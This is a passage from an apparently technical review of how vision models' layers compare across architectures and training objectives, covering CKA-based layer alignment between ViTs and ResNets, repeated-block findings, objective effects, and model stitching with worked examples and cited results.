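The uneven but ordered match between layers disappeared on both CIFAR datasets. On SVHN, the lower layers of the ViT and ResNet still matched each other, and the highest ViT layers still matched no ResNet layers, but the ViT took more layers than before to reach similar representations.

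Zhu and colleagues suggest that SVHN is simple enough for a ViT to learn local attention. SVHN also has 600,000 images, compared with 50,000 training images in each CIFAR dataset, so its size could contribute. The CIFAR results are weak evidence on whether two successful models share processing, because the ViTs performed much worse than the ResNets. On SVHN, where both models did well, the layers still matched in order but the proportions changed, so half a ResNet does not always correspond to a quarter of a ViT.

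### Aligning models that spread their steps differently

If the halfway point of a ResNet matches a layer a quarter of the way through a ViT, comparing both models at half depth makes them look more different than they are. Finding the best match for each layer separately avoids this problem but ignores the order of the layers. An order-preserving alignment also allows matches at different depths, but requires them to follow the same order in both models.

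*On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to match layers between networks of the same family but different depth, so that the networks can be merged. Each layer of the shallower network is matched to a different layer of the deeper one. The first layers must match each other, as must the last, and the matching must keep the layers in order. Among the matchings that meet these conditions, the method chooses the one with the smallest sum of 1 − CKA over all matched pairs.

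Suppose model A has three layers, model B has five, and CKA between them is:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Comparing layers with the same number gives scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, which suggests that the models diverge. Comparing A2 with B3, the nearest layer in relative depth, still gives only 0.6. The alignment must match A1 with B1 and A3 with B5, so only A2's match can vary. The total dissimilarity (the sum of 1 − score) is 0.7 if A2 matches B2, 0.6 for B3 and 0.3 for B4. The best alignment therefore pairs A2 with B4, and all three pairs score 0.9. The models share three stages, but B uses more layers for the first.

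For larger networks, one can build up the solution step by step. Let S(i, j) be the lowest cost of matching the first i layers of A to layers among the first j of B. Then

S(i, j) = min[S(i, j−1), S(i−1, j−1) + cost of matching Aᵢ to Bⱼ]

The first option skips layer j of B, and the second matches it to layer i of A. Filling in a table of these values takes time proportional to the product of the two depths.

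The alignment shows when a stage of A is missing from B. If A2 scored at most 0.3 with every layer of B, every alignment would include that poor match. The alignment also shows when two stages are in reverse order. Suppose two four-layer models both start with edges and end with objects, but one represents colour in layer 2 and shape in layer 3, and the other does the opposite. If CKA is 0.9 between layers of the same kind and 0.2 between colour and shape, the alignment gives 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. Searching for each layer's best match separately would pair layer 2 of each model with layer 3 of the other and give 0.9 throughout.

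But it can hide extra steps in the deeper model, because skipped layers add nothing to the total. In the example, B2 and B3 could compute anything without changing the total. If the deeper model were a ViT whose last third matched nothing in a CNN, only its final layer would have to appear in the alignment. A study should therefore report the skipped layers as well as the total.

*Training-free Heterogeneous Model Merging* (2025) instead divides the deeper model into segments of consecutive, similar layers and matches whole segments. In language models, Shah and Khosla's joint matching often spread one layer of the shallower model over several neighbouring layers of the deeper one. *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) penalises advancing through one model but not the other, and the penalty grows with the difference in relative depth. This penalty can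 prevent implausible matches, but it would also penalise the uneven matches between ResNets and ViTs.

### Repeated and redundant layers

Several layers of a ViT may together make up one step. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, compared the direction of each patch's vector across layers. In ViTs with various sizes and objectives, consecutive layers formed a few phases, with high similarity within each phase. To test whether the layers in a phase do interchangeable work, they replaced the twelve blocks of a DINOv2 model with two, three or four blocks, each applied several times in a row, and trained these to reproduce the original activations after every layer.

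With linear probes on ImageNet, two repeated blocks reached 81.2% accuracy and three reached 83.0%, compared with 84.5% for the original model. In the original, replacing a layer with another from the same phase preserved accuracy, but using one from a different phase made the model fail. The phases therefore reflect what the layers do as well as how similar their outputs are.

The repetition is not exact, because each repeated block also received a learned signal indicating which layer it should reproduce. Some of the repetition is also present before training. Jacobs and colleagues found that repeated blocks reproduced the activations of untrained ViTs even better than those of trained ones. They also found that skipping random layers during training, a technique called stochastic depth, made a ViT's layers more alike and easier to replace with repeated blocks. Two ViTs with the same architecture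 and objective could therefore differ in how clearly their layers form phases.

*A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (Tomar, Aasan and colleagues, 2026) disputes that similar layers imply a repeated operation, since layers that perform quite different operations could produce the same pattern if their updates are small. Tomar, Aasan and colleagues replaced each group of similar layers with one new layer, rather than a repeated block, and trained it to produce the group's final output. This reduced three ViTs from twelve layers to six. ImageNet accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.8% for the supervised DeiT-III, from 84.6% to 84.2% for DINOv2 and from 85.2% to 84.4% for DINOv3.

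Performance fell more on segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. The standard overlap score dropped from 47.3 to 42.9 for DINOv2 and from 54.9 to 47.4 for DINOv3. Repeated blocks scored somewhat higher, at 44.2 and 49.1. Many of the intermediate steps therefore seem dispensable for recognising the main object but more important for determining where things are.

Both approaches show that a model can reach nearly the same result with fewer distinct operations, but neither shows which procedure the original model used. Other researchers build the repetition in from the start. The model in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) applies a single block throughout, so researchers can follow the same attention heads from step to step. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) adjusts the weights of its single block according to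 depth, because layers in ordinary ViTs behave differently despite their similar representations.

A model's twelve layers therefore need not correspond to twelve distinct phases of processing. If the phases begin at different layers in two models, matching the models by phase may be more informative than matching them layer by layer.

### Whether the 2021 differences persist

Raghu and colleagues matched the data and the objective, but other parts of training can also affect intermediate layers. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) finds that the way representations develop during training depends on both the optimiser and whether the model is a ResNet or a ViT.

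The finding that representations change more gradually in ViTs than in CNNs has the most consistent support. Mahaut and Baroni found this difference between two supervised classifiers, and it was smaller but still present when the ConvNeXt was trained with DINOv3's objective. The early changes in their ViT also fit the 2021 finding that a ViT needs relatively few layers to reach representations like a ResNet's. However, the ConvNeXt's irregular changes make it difficult to tell whether its layers correspond to the ViT's in the same uneven proportions.

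Skip connections do not have a strong influence in every ViT. Tomar and colleagues found that in the late layers of self-supervised ViTs, the updates to the patches were larger than the accumulated representation, whereas in the 2021 ViT most late patch content came through the skip connections. Large updates can still leave late layers similar under cosine similarity if they point in nearly the same direction as the representation they are added to. Consistent with this, Jacobs and colleagues found that vectors grew longer in late layers while their directions settled.

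*Norm or Direction?* (2026) compares MambaOut, a recent CNN, with VMamba, which passes information across the image by scanning it in several directions. The two models' early stages had high CKA with each other, but VMamba's final stage differed from MambaOut and from its own earlier blocks. In the 2021 comparison, the early layers also differed.

No single comparison of a CNN with a ViT can therefore establish how architecture alone changes the steps. A better test would use a set of models like the 35 in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), which were trained only on ImageNet and include supervised and self-supervised versions of both CNNs and transformers. Aligning all their layers in order would show whether the uneven matches depend on the architecture or the training objective. Architecture may well affect the intermediate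 steps more than the final representations, since Mahner and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on how widely models shared their final dimensions when the training task was the same.

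## How the training objective changes the intermediate steps

Comparing models with the same architecture can show how the training objective affects them. In the Taskonomy models, which share an architecture and training images, the task had a large effect on the final representations. In CNNs, the accumulated representations mostly support the idea that models trained on different tasks process images alike for most of the network and adapt to their tasks only in the last layers. But what each block adds to those representations can differ much earlier. In ViTs that learn to reconstruct images, the accumulated representations also diverge early.

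### A ResNet trained with and without labels

In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 networks, each from different random starting weights, on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. Three networks learned to predict the labels, and three learned with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses no labels.

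ResNet-50 has 16 blocks in four groups of 3, 4, 6 and 3. For each block, the researchers recorded the residual update and the accumulated representation after adding it. They used linear CKA on 10,000 test photographs to compare every block of the SimCLR networks with every block of the supervised ones.

Grigg and colleagues conclude that "similar representations are learned in a dissimilar way". The updates were similar in the very early blocks, perhaps because both objectives require basic features such as edge detectors, but their similarity dropped substantially after that. The accumulated representations remained highly similar at matching blocks through the middle of the network and diverged rapidly only in the last group.

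In the middle, the SimCLR network resembled earlier blocks of the supervised network more than the corresponding block at the start of each new group, and then caught up. The researchers suggest that each group has a wider range of inputs to compress because SimCLR strongly alters the training images.

Random starting weights do not explain the different updates. When two networks had the same objective, each update in one mainly resembled the update at the same position in the other. But SimCLR also used stronger image alterations than supervised training and made 1,300 passes through the images instead of 300, and either difference could have contributed.

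### How different updates can produce similar totals

Both findings can hold because each block adds its update to a running total. Suppose two models process the four pictures from the earlier example, and each property has its own unit. In both models, the running total has colour, c, at strength 3 before a pair of blocks. Model A's first block adds shape, s, and its second adds t, which groups red circles with blue squares. Model B's blocks add them in the reverse order.

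| Position | Total in A | Total in B | CKA of updates | CKA of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blocks | 3c | 3c | – | 1 |
| After block 1 | 3c, s | 3c, t | 0 | 0.99 |
| After block 2 | 3c, s, t | 3c, t, s | 0 | 1 |

The two models' updates at each position have nothing in common, but their totals are nearly the same. The totals agree at the end because both models have added the same things, though in a different order, and they agree halfway through because colour dominates. Colour has three times the strength of a property of strength 1, and so nine times the variance in each model. Linear CKA therefore gives a match on colour 81 times as much weight. If colour also had strength 1, CKA after the first block would be only 0.5.

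These two reasons suggest different interpretations of the ResNet result. The networks might perform mostly the same steps in a different order. Comparing all pairs of blocks would reveal this in the simplest case, where A's first update is identical to B's second, but could miss a step that one network completes in a single block and the other spreads over several. Alternatively, a few large directions from the early blocks might dominate the totals throughout the middle of the network, so the networks could differ in many smaller directions that matter for their tasks but hardly affect CKA. Repeating the comparison after removing the largest shared directions would help distinguish these possibilities.

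The images could also account for some of the agreement. Grigg and colleagues flattened each grid of activations into one vector, so two photographs with a similar layout could produce similar vectors in both networks. They did not include untrained networks as a baseline. The recorded updates also leave out part of what each block does, because the first block of each group applies learned weights to the skip connection and every block sets negative values to zero after the addition.

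### CNNs trained to estimate position, distance and rotation

Training with labels and contrastive learning both encourage a model to recognise objects, so one might expect them to produce similar middle layers. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares tasks that differ more, to find which ones produce networks that resemble the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. To get exact labels, the researchers rendered 1.3 million pictures with a 3D graphics program. Each picture showed one object from one of 117 categories, in a random position and pose against a random background.

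They trained copies of ResNet-18 on these pictures to estimate the object's distance, position in the picture, rotation, category, exact identity, or combinations of these. Distance requires one output number and category requires 117. They then used linear CKA on 2,000 new pictures to compare the networks at one point in each of the four stages.

The networks were very similar in the first three stages and diverged in the last, where the rotation networks differed most from the others. In the early and middle stages, networks trained for different properties were often about as similar as networks trained for the same property from different random seeds. This comparison is stronger evidence of similarity than a high CKA score alone. But the researchers measured the accumulated representations, so the updates may have diverged before the last stage, as they did in the supervised and SimCLR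 networks.

Xie and colleagues suggest that networks trained to estimate different properties become similar partly because the training pictures vary in all of those properties. To test this, they trained networks on spatial tasks with pictures from either one category or all 117. They then trained linear probes to predict the category from each layer, although the networks had never been trained to predict it. Category was easier to decode from the intermediate layers of the networks trained on all the categories, possibly because these networks had seen the kinds of object in the test, while the others had seen only one kind.

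In a second experiment, the object was either always at the centre of the picture or in a random position. When position varied, networks trained to recognise categories represented position better in their intermediate layers but became more invariant to it in the last two layers. Variation that is irrelevant to the task can therefore add information to the middle of a network even if the final layers discard it.

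### Why the last layers diverge

Early and middle layers supply information for everything that follows, and many tasks can use the same edges, textures and parts. The last layers only have to supply the head, so the training objective more directly influences what they keep.

In classification, the head computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the final representation. The training objective depends on the image only through these scores. Giving two dogs of the same breed identical vectors therefore does not worsen the objective, while differences between their vectors that lower the correct class's score do. Training can improve the objective by discarding detail within each class.

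In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet photographs with nine versions of the classification objective. The networks had similar representations in most of their layers. Consistent differences between objectives appeared only in the last third of the network, where they were larger than the differences between two networks trained with the same objective.

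Every version of the objective that was more accurate than the standard one also separated the classes more and reduced the variation within them. One version, based on the angles between vectors, increased ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.9%. But when the researchers trained a linear classifier to identify car models from the final representation, its accuracy was 36.7% with this version, compared with 60.3% with the standard objective. The final layers had made the details that distinguish cars harder to recover. When the researchers retrained the whole network on the cars, both versions reached 91.3%.

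SimCLR's objective rewards something else. For one altered view of a photograph, the loss is

L = −log [e^(sim(v, v′)/τ) / Σ e^(sim(v, u)/τ)]

v and v′ are the vectors of two views of the same photograph, sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and τ is a constant. The sum runs over v′ and the views of all the other photographs in the batch. Suppose the photograph shows a dog, and the only other vector comes from a photograph of another dog of the same breed. If all three vectors point in the same direction, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the second dog's vector is at right angles to the other two and τ is 0.5, the loss is about 0.13. SimCLR therefore rewards separating two dogs that a classifier can treat as identical. It also rewards ignoring differences between two views of one photograph, such as those caused by cropping.

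Grigg and colleagues measured both effects by altering every test photograph in two ways and computing CKA between the two sets of representations at each layer. In SimCLR, the sets became more similar with depth, especially in the last few layers and the head. In the supervised network, they became less similar until the last group of layers, where the score rose slightly. They tested each network with the kind of alterations used in its own training, so the trends are more informative than a comparison of the two networks' scores.

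They also compared each layer with the class labels. Similarity to the labels rose throughout both networks, but much faster in the supervised network's last group. Linear probes in both networks predicted the class better at each stage. The final representations therefore diverged while both became more useful for classification.

A model trained to predict the colour of the next pixel needs local detail in its last layers, while the object's class helps only indirectly. This could explain why iGPT represents classes best in its middle layers. *Layer by Layer* (2025) finds that vision models trained to predict the next element compress information strongly in their middle layers, as language models do, while most other ViTs build up their features more evenly. It attributes the difference to the training objective rather than to whether the data are images or text.

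In a masked autoencoder, the encoder passes its final representation to a separate decoder, which reconstructs the pixels of the missing patches. The encoder must therefore retain enough local information for the decoder to do this.

### Matching views and reconstructing patches

In ViTs, the training objective can affect earlier layers as well as the last ones. *Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) compared three ViTs with the same twelve-block architecture, all trained on ImageNet without labels. MoCo-v3 and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, both learn to match different views of a photograph, but MoCo-v3 uses contrastive learning and DINO uses self-distillation. The third model was a masked autoencoder.

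The two view-matching models, MoCo-v3 and DINO, had very similar representations in the early and middle layers and differed mainly in the last three blocks. The masked autoencoder was very different from both. The first quarter of its layers corresponded to the first half of theirs, and its other three quarters corresponded to their second half. The training objective can therefore produce uneven matches between ViTs with the same design, like those between a ResNet and a ViT.

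The largest differences were in the attention layers and the normalisation layers before them. MoCo-v3's early and middle attention layers did not resemble any attention layer in the masked autoencoder. The normalisation layers rescale the accumulated representation, so the differences extend beyond what attention adds to it.

When images were classified at each depth by their 20 nearest neighbours, the masked autoencoder started to fall behind MoCo-v3 after the third block, and its classes became less separate after the first few layers. Some of the missing information about classes was in earlier layers. A linear probe on its last layer reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 70.1% for a probe that used all the layers. DINO's final representation already contained the useful information, and adding the other layers reduced accuracy slightly, from 77.8% to 77.2%.

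Shekhar and colleagues also generated images from the final representations to see which details were missing. For the view-matching models, the generated objects could face either way, which suggests that these models' final representations are invariant to horizontal flips. This was not the case for the masked autoencoder.

*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park et al., 2023) describes a similar contrast. Models trained with a contrastive objective attended over longer distances and captured the shapes of objects, especially in later layers. Models trained with masking relied more on fine texture, and their early layers mattered most. Attention in the contrastive models also became very uniform across patches and heads, which made their representations less varied.

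Shekhar and colleagues also included CNNs to compare the influence of objective and architecture. A CNN and a ViT that both learned by matching views were consistently more similar than two ViTs when one matched views and the other reconstructed patches. But a CNN and a ViT that were both trained to reconstruct images were only about as similar, at similar depths, as two ViTs with different objectives. The researchers conclude that the objective matters more than the architecture, but the evidence is stronger for models that match views.

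### Training with text

Training on images and their captions seems to add a step near the end of processing. *Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) compared three ViTs to find the depth at which a photograph of a horse and a picture of the printed word "horse" receive related representations. The models had about one billion parameters each and were trained on the same data. One was a version of the image-text model CLIP, and the other two used the DINO and masked autoencoder objectives.

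At every layer, one linear classifier was trained on photographs and tested on printed class names, and another was trained on the names and tested on photographs. In CLIP, recognition of photographs rose steeply from a relative depth of 0.4 and recognition of words from 0.6, but classifiers began to transfer between the two only after 0.9. In the other two models, recognition of both photographs and words was good by a depth of 0.6 to 0.7, but transfer stayed near chance at every layer.

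To rule out a match based on spelling alone, one test compared each photograph with its correct name and with a similarly spelled word, such as "house" for a horse. Only CLIP's deepest layers clearly favoured the correct word. These layers therefore connect photographs and pictures of words by meaning, although the probes do not show how the model computes the connection.

This step may not require text. A DINO model with seven billion parameters, trained on eight billion images, also showed clear transfer in its deep layers. Increasing model size from 300 million to two billion parameters had little effect when the training set was fixed at two billion images. The largest model had both more parameters and more data, so Karki and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two.

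*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) also trains CLIP and DINO on the same images, with the same optimiser and number of passes. In CLIP's final representation, images were close if they showed the same kind of object or contained the same text. DINO was more sensitive to colour and visual style. This supports the view that captions change which properties dominate the final representation, but the paper does not trace how that change develops across the layers.

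### Which effects survive matched training

When architecture and training images are held fixed, the training objective has three effects. CNNs trained for different recognition or spatial tasks diverge mainly near the output. Masked reconstruction changes a ViT's representations from an early stage. Captions help connect pictures and words in the last tenth of a ViT. The CNN result applies to accumulated representations, because of these CNN studies, only Grigg and colleagues' compared the updates.

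The low-level detail in the late layers of DINOv2 and iGPT is harder to attribute to the objective, because those models were not matched. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) has the same problem, since its models differed in training images as well as objectives. It trains probes to decide whether two patches belong to the same object. Among ViTs of the same size, DINOv2 began to represent this information in its middle layers and represented it best in its later ones, while CLIP and a supervised ViT changed little with depth.

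Models trained with different objectives can show similar trends across their layers. In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) tested how well a linear probe could predict the balance of coarse and fine patterns in an image. In two CLIP models and DINOv2, prediction was best at the middle layer they tested, then declined towards the output but remained better than at the first layer. However, they tested only four points in each model. They also used the class token for CLIP's middle layer but the average of the patches for DINOv2's, so the scores are not directly comparable.

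*ViT-Split* (2025) reports that the layers of DINOv2, SAM (a model that outlines objects) and a masked autoencoder all divide into an early group and a late group. Within each model, layers in the same group have similar representations, but the late groups may not represent the same things across models.

The effect of the training task can also depend on the architecture. *Norm or Direction?* finds low CKA between the final stages of VMamba models trained for classification and segmentation, while the corresponding versions of MambaOut, a CNN, remain similar throughout.

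### Final representations across different sets of images

The objective also affects whether two models' similarity on one set of images predicts their similarity on another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* tests this with 64 models and 23 datasets, including everyday photographs, satellite pictures and medical images. For each dataset, it computes linear CKA between the final representations of every pair of models. It then correlates the scores from one dataset with those from another.

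A high correlation means the same pairs of models are relatively similar on both datasets, even if their scores change. For example, three pairs might score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 on photographs of objects and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 on satellite pictures. Every pair is less similar on the satellite pictures, but the correlation is 1. Across all the models and datasets, the average correlation was 0.76.

Models trained without labels or text had the most consistent similarity to other models across datasets. Image-text models had the most similar representations overall, but their similarity to supervised models varied most between datasets. One proposed explanation is that labels and captions tie a representation to particular categories, so it works differently on images outside those categories.

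The models' training data varied with their objectives. For instance, none of the image-text models was trained on ImageNet, and only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets. As a partial control, the study examined ResNet-50 and a large ViT, each trained with all three kinds of objective. The self-supervised models again had the most consistent relationships with both architectures, but the training data still differed. Pairs of supervised models were less consistent than pairs of image-text models under linear CKA, but more consistent under a version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours.

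The choice of layer may also matter, because a self-supervised model usually has additional layers in its head, where much of the adaptation to its objective can take place. Grigg and colleagues found that SimCLR's invariance to alterations kept increasing in the head. The final representation of such a model, taken before the head, may therefore be further from its training task than the penultimate layer of a classifier. The study's method works for any layer, but the study has not yet shown whether the consistency of intermediate representations also depends on the objective.

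### Similar errors

Models can also be compared by the mistakes they make. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, tested 24 supervised CNNs and eight contrastive ones on distorted and unusual images. They measured error consistency, κ, which corrects the agreement between two models for the agreement expected by chance:

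κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, two models agree on an image if both classify it correctly or both classify it wrongly. Two models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5.

Supervised and contrastive models agreed with each other as much as models of the same kind did on silhouettes, outline drawings and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Both kinds agreed much less with people. Most contrastive models also relied much more on texture than on shape, as supervised CNNs typically do. In some tests, SimCLR relied less on texture and coped much better with some kinds of noise and with low contrast, but it is unclear whether this came from its training objective or from how its training images were altered.

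Geirhos and colleagues interpret the shared errors as evidence of similar processing, but they measured only behaviour. They obtained the contrastive models' predictions using classifiers trained with ImageNet labels, which could have made the errors more alike. The models could also share errors because the images lack information that both need. In the colour-and-shape example, both models would fail on a picture too dark to show either property, whichever property each separates first.

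## Swapping layers between models, and when a successful swap misleads

We can't tell from shared errors whether two models take the same steps. Stitching is a more direct test because it checks whether one model's later layers can use the output of another's early layers. Very different ViTs pass with the right training. But models that use different properties of the image can pass too, and even random vectors can replace a model's early layers. A successful swap therefore needs further checks before it counts as evidence of shared processing.

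### How stitching works

Suppose model A supplies the early layers and model B the later ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze all the weights of both models.
2. Cut each model at a chosen layer, then keep the part of A before the cut and the part of B after it.
3. Put a small trainable layer between the two parts.
4. Train this connecting layer on a set of images.
5. Measure the joined model's accuracy on new images and compare it with B's own.

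If R_A(x) is A's representation of image x at the cut, S is the connecting layer and T_B stands for B's remaining layers, the joined model computes

T_B(S(R_A(x)))

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. They found that some early layers of a CNN trained to recognise scenes also worked in AlexNet, a CNN trained to recognise objects. Two groups later independently developed stitching into a general way to compare networks: Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, and Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*.

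The connecting layer has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn to do processing that A's layers don't. In CNNs, it usually applies the same linear map to each position separately, so it cannot combine neighbouring positions. In ViTs, it does the same to each patch vector. To check that the connecting layer was weak enough, Bansal and colleagues replaced A with an untrained network. The joined model then performed badly, especially when the cut was deep. At a shallow cut, even random early layers can give a trained B usable input, so success there is weaker evidence that A and B learned the same thing.

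A swap can succeed between the colour-first and shape-first models even though they emphasise the two properties in a different order. When each middle layer held its weaker property at a tenth of the strength of the other, CKA between the layers was only 0.02. But if A is the colour-first model, a linear connecting layer can divide colour by ten and multiply shape by ten, which gives B's later layers the same input they get from B's own middle layer. Stitching tests whether B can use the information in A's layer after a simple conversion, not whether the two layers arrange images alike.

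### Three targets for the connecting layer

Researchers train the connecting layer in three main ways. Layer matching minimises the distance between its output and B's own representation at the cut, averaged over the training images:

L_layer = mean of ‖S(R_A(x)) − R_B(x)‖²

Final-feature matching compares the final representations instead:

L_final = mean of ‖T_B(S(R_A(x))) − T_B(R_B(x))‖²

Task-loss training uses the correct label y. If h is the classifier on top of the joined model and ℓ is the classification loss, it minimises

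L_task = mean of ℓ(h(T_B(S(R_A(x)))), y)

Layer matching and final-feature matching need no labels. Layer matching treats all errors of the same size alike, even if B's later layers would suppress one and amplify another, while final-feature matching takes those later layers into account. Task-loss training favors any input to B that leads to the right label, whether or not it resembles B's usual activations.

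The choice between task-loss training and layer matching matters even when the two networks differ only in their starting weights. Csiszárik and colleagues joined pairs of such CNNs. With ResNet-20, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, task-loss training recovered nearly all of the original accuracy at most cuts. The worst cut was after the first convolution, where the joined network still reached 80% of B's accuracy. Layer matching worked at many cuts, but accuracy collapsed at others.

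Bansal and colleagues used the task loss and found that networks with different starting weights could exchange layers at any depth, with at most 3 percentage points of additional error. This held for six designs, including a ViT. Supervised and self-supervised ResNet-50 networks could also exchange layers, with at most 5 points of additional error. For a supervised ResNet-18 and one trained with SimCLR, CKA varied from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the additional error never exceeded 3 points.

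Bansal and colleagues also tested a network that had learned only to tell animals from objects. It could supply the first half of the layers for a ten-class network without a loss of accuracy. Layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. They concluded that successful networks learn similar representations and that better networks learn better versions of them.

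### Joining DINOv2 and SigLIP 2

In most of these experiments, A, B and the connecting layer were trained on the same dataset. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested large ViTs that differ in both training data and objective. Their main pair was DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, which both have 24 layers. SigLIP 2 was trained on images paired with text, and also with self-distillation and masked prediction. The connecting layer was a two-layer nonlinear network that processed each patch separately.

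The researchers tested the models on sorting satellite photographs from the fMoW dataset into 62 categories, such as airfields and hospitals. They used 14,260 images for training and 1,612 for testing. Neither model had been built for these categories, so the researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's final representation. Without stitching, the classifier reached 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP 2.

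The researchers then joined the first two layers of DINOv2 to the remaining layers of SigLIP 2. With the task loss alone, accuracy was 25.1%, far below either original model. Training first to match the final features, and then on the task loss, raised accuracy to 51.7%. In the opposite direction, from SigLIP 2 to DINOv2, the same change raised accuracy from 38.7% to 53.8%. Matching first made much less difference when the models were joined at a deep layer. At layer 22, the DINOv2-to-SigLIP 2 model reached 68.6% with the task loss alone and 71.8% with final-feature matching first.

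An accuracy of 71.8% is well above both probes, but that comparison is unfair to the original models. The connecting layer learned from satellite images, while the original models had only a new linear classifier. Mai and colleagues therefore ran a self-stitch control, in which they inserted the same kind of connecting layer into a single model and trained it in the same two stages. The accuracies in percent were:

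| Early layers → later layers | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → DINOv2 | 41.5 | 59.7 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| SigLIP 2 → SigLIP 2 | 50.5 | 62.0 | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2 | 55.8 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2 | 53.8 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |

Most of the improvement at layer 22 also appears in the controls, so that part comes from adapting to the new task. The joined models still did better than the controls at every cut. (The paper also gives 59.8% for DINOv2 to SigLIP 2 at layer 6, which would make the gap larger.) Mai and colleagues conclude that joining the models combines their strengths. The gaps of 2 to 3 points at layer 22 are modest, because with 1,612 test images, sampling error is about one percentage point for a score near 70%. But the joined models also usually beat the controls on photographs of aircraft and of moths and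 butterflies, and slightly on a segmentation task.

When SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 were joined at layer 22, the model that supplied the first 22 layers had more influence than the other on which satellite images the joined model classified correctly. On 313 images, one control model was right and the other was wrong. The SigLIP 2-to-DINOv2 model got the same result as the SigLIP 2 control on 202 of these, and the DINOv2-to-SigLIP 2 model got the same result as the DINOv2 control on 188.

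### Why shallow swaps are hardest

The low scores at layer 2 seem to conflict with the common view that early layers are nearly universal. Kapoor and colleagues found that retrained copies of a model align best in their first layers. Mai and colleagues suggest that early layers may hold features specific to each model's pretraining. The low scores could also arise because training fails to find a good connecting layer, or because the frozen layers after the cut amplify small errors.

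The 25.1% score was certainly a training failure, because the same models, cut and kind of connecting layer also reached 51.7%. With a shallow cut, the signal from the classifier must pass back through 22 frozen layers before it reaches the only part of the two models that can change. Task-loss training could even undo earlier progress. A linear probe on the joined model scored 49.4% after layer matching alone, but accuracy was 33.1% after further training with the task loss.

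The controls also show that a connecting layer can lower performance even without differences between models. DINOv2 reached 46.7% without a connecting layer but only 41.5% with one at layer 6, and SigLIP 2 fell from 53.5% to 50.5%. Passing the activations through unchanged would have avoided the loss. Either the connecting layer could not do this accurately enough, or it learned a mapping that worked worse on new images.

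Errors also appear to grow after the cut. After layer matching, the distance to B's representation at the cut was only about 0.001, but the final representations still differed considerably, especially for shallow cuts. Distances at different layers are hard to compare because activations may be larger in one layer than in the other. Comparing the two matching methods at the final layer avoids this problem. Final-feature matching left a much smaller distance there than layer matching did, although both gave similarly small distances at the cut. Errors of about the same size can therefore have very different effects in later layers.

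Two mechanisms could produce this result. First, the frozen layers could amplify the error. If each layer enlarged it by 20%, it would grow about 55-fold over 22 layers but only 1.4-fold over two. Second, even a small error could lie in a direction that carries information the later layers need. In the colour-first model, shape accounts for only about 1% of the variance in the middle layer, so a connecting layer that reproduced colour perfectly but lost shape entirely would have a relative squared error of about 1%. The later layers could then no longer distinguish circles from squares.

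Real differences between the early layers may still contribute. When Mai and colleagues replaced the nonlinear connecting layer with a linear one, accuracy from DINOv2 to SigLIP 2 at layer 2 fell from 51.7% to 26.1%. In the opposite direction, it fell only from 53.8% to 50.3%. By layer 6, the type of connecting layer made little difference from DINOv2 to SigLIP 2. The layer 2 results suggest that DINOv2's second layer contains much of the information SigLIP 2's later layers use, but in a form that a linear map can't easily convert. The linear layer could also have been harder to train from DINOv2 to SigLIP 2.

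But accuracy also rose with depth when DINOv2 was joined to itself, from 41.5% at layer 6 to 69.9% at layer 22, so the difference between the models cannot be the main reason shallow swaps score lower than deep ones. A connecting layer near the end receives features that already separate many kinds of object and can adapt them to the satellite categories, while one near the start can influence those features only through many layers that it cannot change. Two models can therefore have similar early layers even though swapping there gives lower accuracy than swapping at late layers.

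### Successful swaps between models that use different cues

A more serious problem is that stitching can work too well. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. One network learned to classify the digit and another the colour, with the other feature varying at random in each case. The researchers then trained the connecting layer on images in which each digit always had the same background colour.

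The early layers of the colour network worked with the later layers of the digit network at every cut tested, and the joined network was more accurate than the digit network alone. By the usual standard, the two networks would count as compatible, although they had learned to use different properties of the image.

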